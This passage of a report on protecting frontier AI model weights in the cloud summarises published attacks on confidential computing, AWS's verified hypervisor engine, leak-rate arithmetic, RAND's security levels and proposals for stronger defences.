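In the table, confidential computing stops PwnEscape because the leaked contents of another customer's virtual machine would have been encrypted. It stops L1TF Reloaded only because the affected Intel processors are too old to support it, so a customer using confidential virtual machines would have been on a different processor. Memory encryption alone would have been a doubtful defense against L1TF Reloaded, because a processor decrypts data before putting it in its cache.

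Confidential computing protects less when the attacker's code runs inside the protected area. If several customers' containers share one confidential virtual machine, NVIDIAScape still lets one customer attack the others. Similarly, if the Cosmos DB gateway had run in a trusted execution environment, the attacker's query would have been inside it too.

The controlled release of the key is the part that would have helped against AttachMe and the actor tokens, because a stolen disk would have been unreadable on a machine running unapproved software. But if the laboratory also kept the rules for releasing the key in Azure, an attacker with administrator rights there might have changed them.

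### Attacks on confidential computing in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail. CyberInsider reports that they placed a homemade device between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The memory encryption was deterministic, so the same data at the same location always produced the same encrypted result. The researchers used these repetitions to recover secret keys from both Intel's and AMD's trusted execution environments (TEEs).

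The attestation keys were especially valuable because someone who has one can sign a false report for an unprotected machine, and the laboratory's key server may then send that machine the key that decrypts the weights. The researchers also ran GPU work outside the protected environment while passing NVIDIA's attestation check.

TEE.fail requires physical access to a server, which another tenant normally doesn't have. A corrupt data-centre employee might have it, and so might a government that can force the provider to cooperate. A laboratory can reduce the danger by accepting attestation reports only from servers it knows are in its provider's buildings.

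Fabricked, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026, needs no physical access. It uses a flaw in how AMD's processors direct memory requests while starting up, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*. The attack succeeded every time, and a malicious cloud host could use it to read and change the memory of confidential virtual machines and forge their attestation reports.

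AMD's protection failed again in 2026. *Third Interconnect Attack to Break AMD SEV-SNP*, by pipogipo, reproduces the summary of an attack called Staleus, which makes the main processor cores and AMD's security co-processor read different contents from the same memory.

A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists earlier attacks, including HyperTheft, which extracted model weights in 2024 by observing patterns in encrypted data. It also lists a weakness Google found in 2025 in how AMD processors checked updates to their microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor.

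RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) found overwhelming agreement among its experts that confidential computing was an important next step. But it said the GPU versions available then were not ready for production, and it called for protection against physical attacks, which those versions lacked. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) is more pessimistic, saying that current trusted execution environments (TEEs) were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries.

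Confidential computing therefore protects better against other tenants than against the provider, even though it is sold mainly as protection from the provider. A tenant would need physical access to the hardware to use TEE.fail. To use Fabricked, a tenant would probably have to escape to the host and then gain control over how the server starts. A provider's staff could have both kinds of access as part of their jobs.

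### What AWS has proved about its hypervisor

AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine tries to make the ordinary boundary between virtual machines more reliable. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) describes a small program beneath the rest of the hypervisor that controls the tables translating a virtual machine's memory addresses into locations in physical memory. If no table gives one customer access to another's private memory, the first customer has no ordinary way to read it.

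AWS wrote the engine in a restricted form of the Rust programming language, so that its engineers could describe the code's behavior mathematically. They then used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks each step of a proof, and produced about 260,000 lines of models and proofs. The main results are:

- **Confidentiality:** changing a virtual machine's private data makes no difference to what others can observe, except through information that the virtual machine is allowed to reveal.
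- **Integrity:** an operation on one virtual machine does not change another's private state.
- **Correctness:** the verified operations do what their specifications require, without memory errors or crashes.

Unlike testing, a proof like this covers every case within its assumptions. It could help prevent bugs like the one that let a contestant take over a second virtual machine on VMware ESXi. Saidi explains that the rest of AWS's hypervisor can't access customers' workloads directly. An attacker who broke in there would still have to get past the engine.

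The proof assumes that the hardware and compiler are correct, so it does not cover hardware flaws such as L1TF. Mulligan wrote that the engine behaved as specified for all operations, but Saidi later described the verification as covering only the calls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. The narrower claim is safer to rely on. AWS plans to extend the proof and to let third parties inspect it and the source code.

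The proof also does not cover the storage service's permission checks, the network cards or most of the control plane. Even if every provider had a similar engine, most of the marks in the table would stay the same. PwnEscape is the most likely exception, because an engine beneath the host's Linux system could have stopped that system from accessing other customers' memory.

### How long it takes to leak a terabyte

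Suppose a laboratory has 1 terabyte of weights, or 8 trillion bits. The Spectre attack on Cloudflare Workers leaked up to 12 bits per second, and PwnEscape leaked about 32 bytes per packet. The table compares both attacks with an ordinary download, assuming 1 million packets per second for PwnEscape and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection for the download.

| Method | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time to copy a 256-bit key |
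|---|---|---|
| Processor leak at 12 bits per second | About 21,000 years | 21 seconds |
| Memory leak at 32 megabytes per second | Under 9 hours | One packet |
| Download with a stolen credential | About 13 minutes | Less than a second |

The nine-hour figure is close to a best case for the thief. At 10,000 packets per second, the same leak would take 36 days. The Hacker News describes how much memory each packet could carry, but a real attacker might have received the same data repeatedly or missed parts of the model. Also, much of a running model would be in the GPU's memory, which the demonstrated leak did not read.

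The memory leak is about 21 million times as fast as the processor leak, but either could expose a key in less than half a minute once the attacker had found it. If that key gave access to the storage service, the attacker could then download the weights at ordinary speed. Which keys and credentials a leak can expose therefore matters more to a laboratory than how fast the leak is, and moving a powerful credential off a shared machine may help more than slowing a leak a thousandfold.

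### What limits on outgoing traffic add

A laboratory can also slow the download. For its fourth security level, RAND recommends hardware, such as a low-capacity cable, that limits how much data can leave the place where the weights are stored. Its example limit is 5% of the size of the weights per year. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 12,700 bits per second. A thief would need 20 years to copy the whole model, whatever credentials they had.

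A thief might not need the whole model. RAND points out that models can still work fairly well with only 4 bits per weight, and that part of a model may be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. It advises laboratories to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the original's size. The theft would then take two years, which still gives the laboratory plenty of time to notice.

A 256-bit key would get through such a limit almost instantly, but it is useless without the encrypted weights, which are as large as the originals and would have to pass through the same limit. The limit protects the weights only if every copy is behind it. If the laboratory keeps a spare copy in its provider's storage service, a thief with the right credential can download it directly.

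The limit also restricts the model's answers. At about four bytes per token (a word or part of a word), 12,700 bits per second allows roughly 400 tokens per second, shared by everyone using that installation. A popular chatbot would need many separate installations or a much higher limit.

Some of RAND's experts thought such limits were extremely useful and did little harm to legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. The arithmetic suggests that the value of a limit depends on the system, since a few hundred tokens per second might be enough for a small research group but not for a public service.

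RAND's suggestions for researchers include an example of 400 kilobytes per hour, which RAND describes as about 100 bits per second, but the correct figure is about 890. RAND also suggests that up to 50 accounts could each have 1 gigabyte of output per month. An attacker who controlled all 50 could take 600 gigabytes in a year, or 60% of a 1-terabyte model. RAND suggests a total of less than 1% a year for this type of access, so a laboratory would need an overall limit as well as a limit on each account.

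### What RAND's security levels require

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 from frontier AI companies, and defined five security levels (SLs) according to the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers | What RAND asks of cloud isolation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A cloud provider's ordinary data centres |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Ordinary data centres, with encrypted weights and well-protected keys |
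| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | A cloud network dedicated to sensitive data, and no machines shared with other organizations |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | At least a separate room, hardware limits on output, and confidential computing when available |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for models in public use |

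By this standard, an ordinary cloud account is acceptable only up to SL2. For SL3, RAND gives the example of using AWS GovCloud, a separate part of AWS for sensitive government work, instead of standard AWS. RAND suspects that a cloud provider's standard service cannot reach SL4, though a more specialized service might.

RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts only if it would hold after all the others had failed. On Cosmos DB, a secret key and a private network would have counted as one layer at most, because both depended on the same gateway.

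RAND's experts largely agreed on the first two security levels but not on the highest ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The table of flaws can't show which view is right, because small research teams found most of the flaws, and a state could combine several of them with bribery or physical access.

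### The proposals that followed

Thiergart and colleagues published a draft standard for SL5 in March 2026. It assumes an attack comparable to the work of 1,000 experts over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion. Laboratories would keep their most sensitive weights in "Weight Enclaves", which run only approved software on a network with no outside connections. Each enclave would be in a single building, and staff would have to carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted physical media.

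This would be hard to combine with training one model across several clouds. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across distant sites might become impossible. But their standard is mainly for models a laboratory uses internally, such as those that automate AI research, so a laboratory could follow it for those models and still rent ordinary cloud capacity to serve less sensitive ones.

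SL5 also needs equipment that doesn't exist yet. *AI Security Priorities* proposes a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the computing that uses them. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach that level. Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029.

Other proposals could be useful sooner. *Foundation for American Innovation's Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends tight control over the storage of checkpoints, the copies of a model that a laboratory saves during training. It also recommends isolating the networks that administrators use to manage servers. Nanos and colleagues found weaknesses in storage and management networks at neoclouds, so these recommendations address problems laboratories could face now.

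A laboratory also needs to protect the secret techniques behind its models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal these techniques and proposes a separate set of security levels for them. Someone can explain some of them in a short conversation, so limiting how fast weights can be copied may not protect the techniques.

### What laboratories say they do

In 2024, RAND noted that several laboratories had published policies tying security requirements to a model's capabilities and risks, but that the policies did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures. Public information about what laboratories do now is also limited. Besides renting bare metal, frontier laboratories insist on "zero-trust" policies, according to Nanos and colleagues, which means a system doesn't trust a request merely because it comes from inside the network. Renting bare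 metal fits RAND's SL3 rule against sharing machines, but SL3 has many other requirements.

Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, as did the head of security at Fluidstack, a neocloud. The draft says that its acknowledgments do not imply endorsement, so it can't be taken as a promise by those companies.

*Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, says that laboratories' actual security levels are not public and that researchers' laptops sometimes still hold weights. A laboratory that allows this does not meet even SL2, which requires weights to stay on servers. Such a laboratory should remove those copies before buying more protection from its cloud provider.

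### The case for trusting a large provider

Large cloud providers probably isolate customers better than most laboratories could on their own. RAND advises organizations at the lower security levels to use existing products and platforms, because anything they build themselves is more likely to introduce flaws than to fix them. It thinks only very well-resourced organizations are likely to gain from building their own systems, and only as additions to established ones.

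AWS (2026) lists its improvements since 2017, the year it says it removed its operators' access to customers' data. The list includes an outside review in 2023 and, in 2025, a way for customers to check the software on their servers. AWS chose what to put on the list, but few laboratories could afford comparable work on a hypervisor. An existing AWS defense also kept customers' data out of reach of L1TF Reloaded. Microsoft's database design was much worse, but the company still blocked the entry point for CosmosEscape within two days.

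Attackers may also be more likely to reach the weights through stolen credentials or careless settings than through a flaw at the provider. RAND describes a breach at the password company LastPass that began with a flaw in media software on an employee's own computer. A fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years. RAND also notes that Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data. It considers insiders one of the biggest risks for a laboratory at SL2.

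The known leaks of leading models support this view. RAND cites one from Meta and, as a more arguable case, one from the French company Mistral. Both companies had already shared the models with outsiders, so nobody needed to break into a cloud to get them. These few examples don't show how the risks compare for a laboratory that shares its weights with nobody.

The argument for using a large provider is convincing for a small company, whose weights would probably be easier to steal if it ran its own servers or rented from a neocloud with weak security. A frontier laboratory has more reason to plan for a provider's mistakes, because it attracts more capable attackers and can afford more defenses. RAND also warns that extra spending against one kind of attack does not make up for gaps in other defenses.

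A laboratory that accepts most of this argument can stay with a large provider and still add its own protections by renting whole servers, holding its keys elsewhere and limiting outgoing traffic. Some of these measures also help against the more likely attacks. A traffic limit slows a dishonest employee as much as an outside hacker, and an employee's stolen password is less useful if the key server releases keys only to approved software. The laboratory can therefore adopt these measures without first deciding which kind of theft is most likely.
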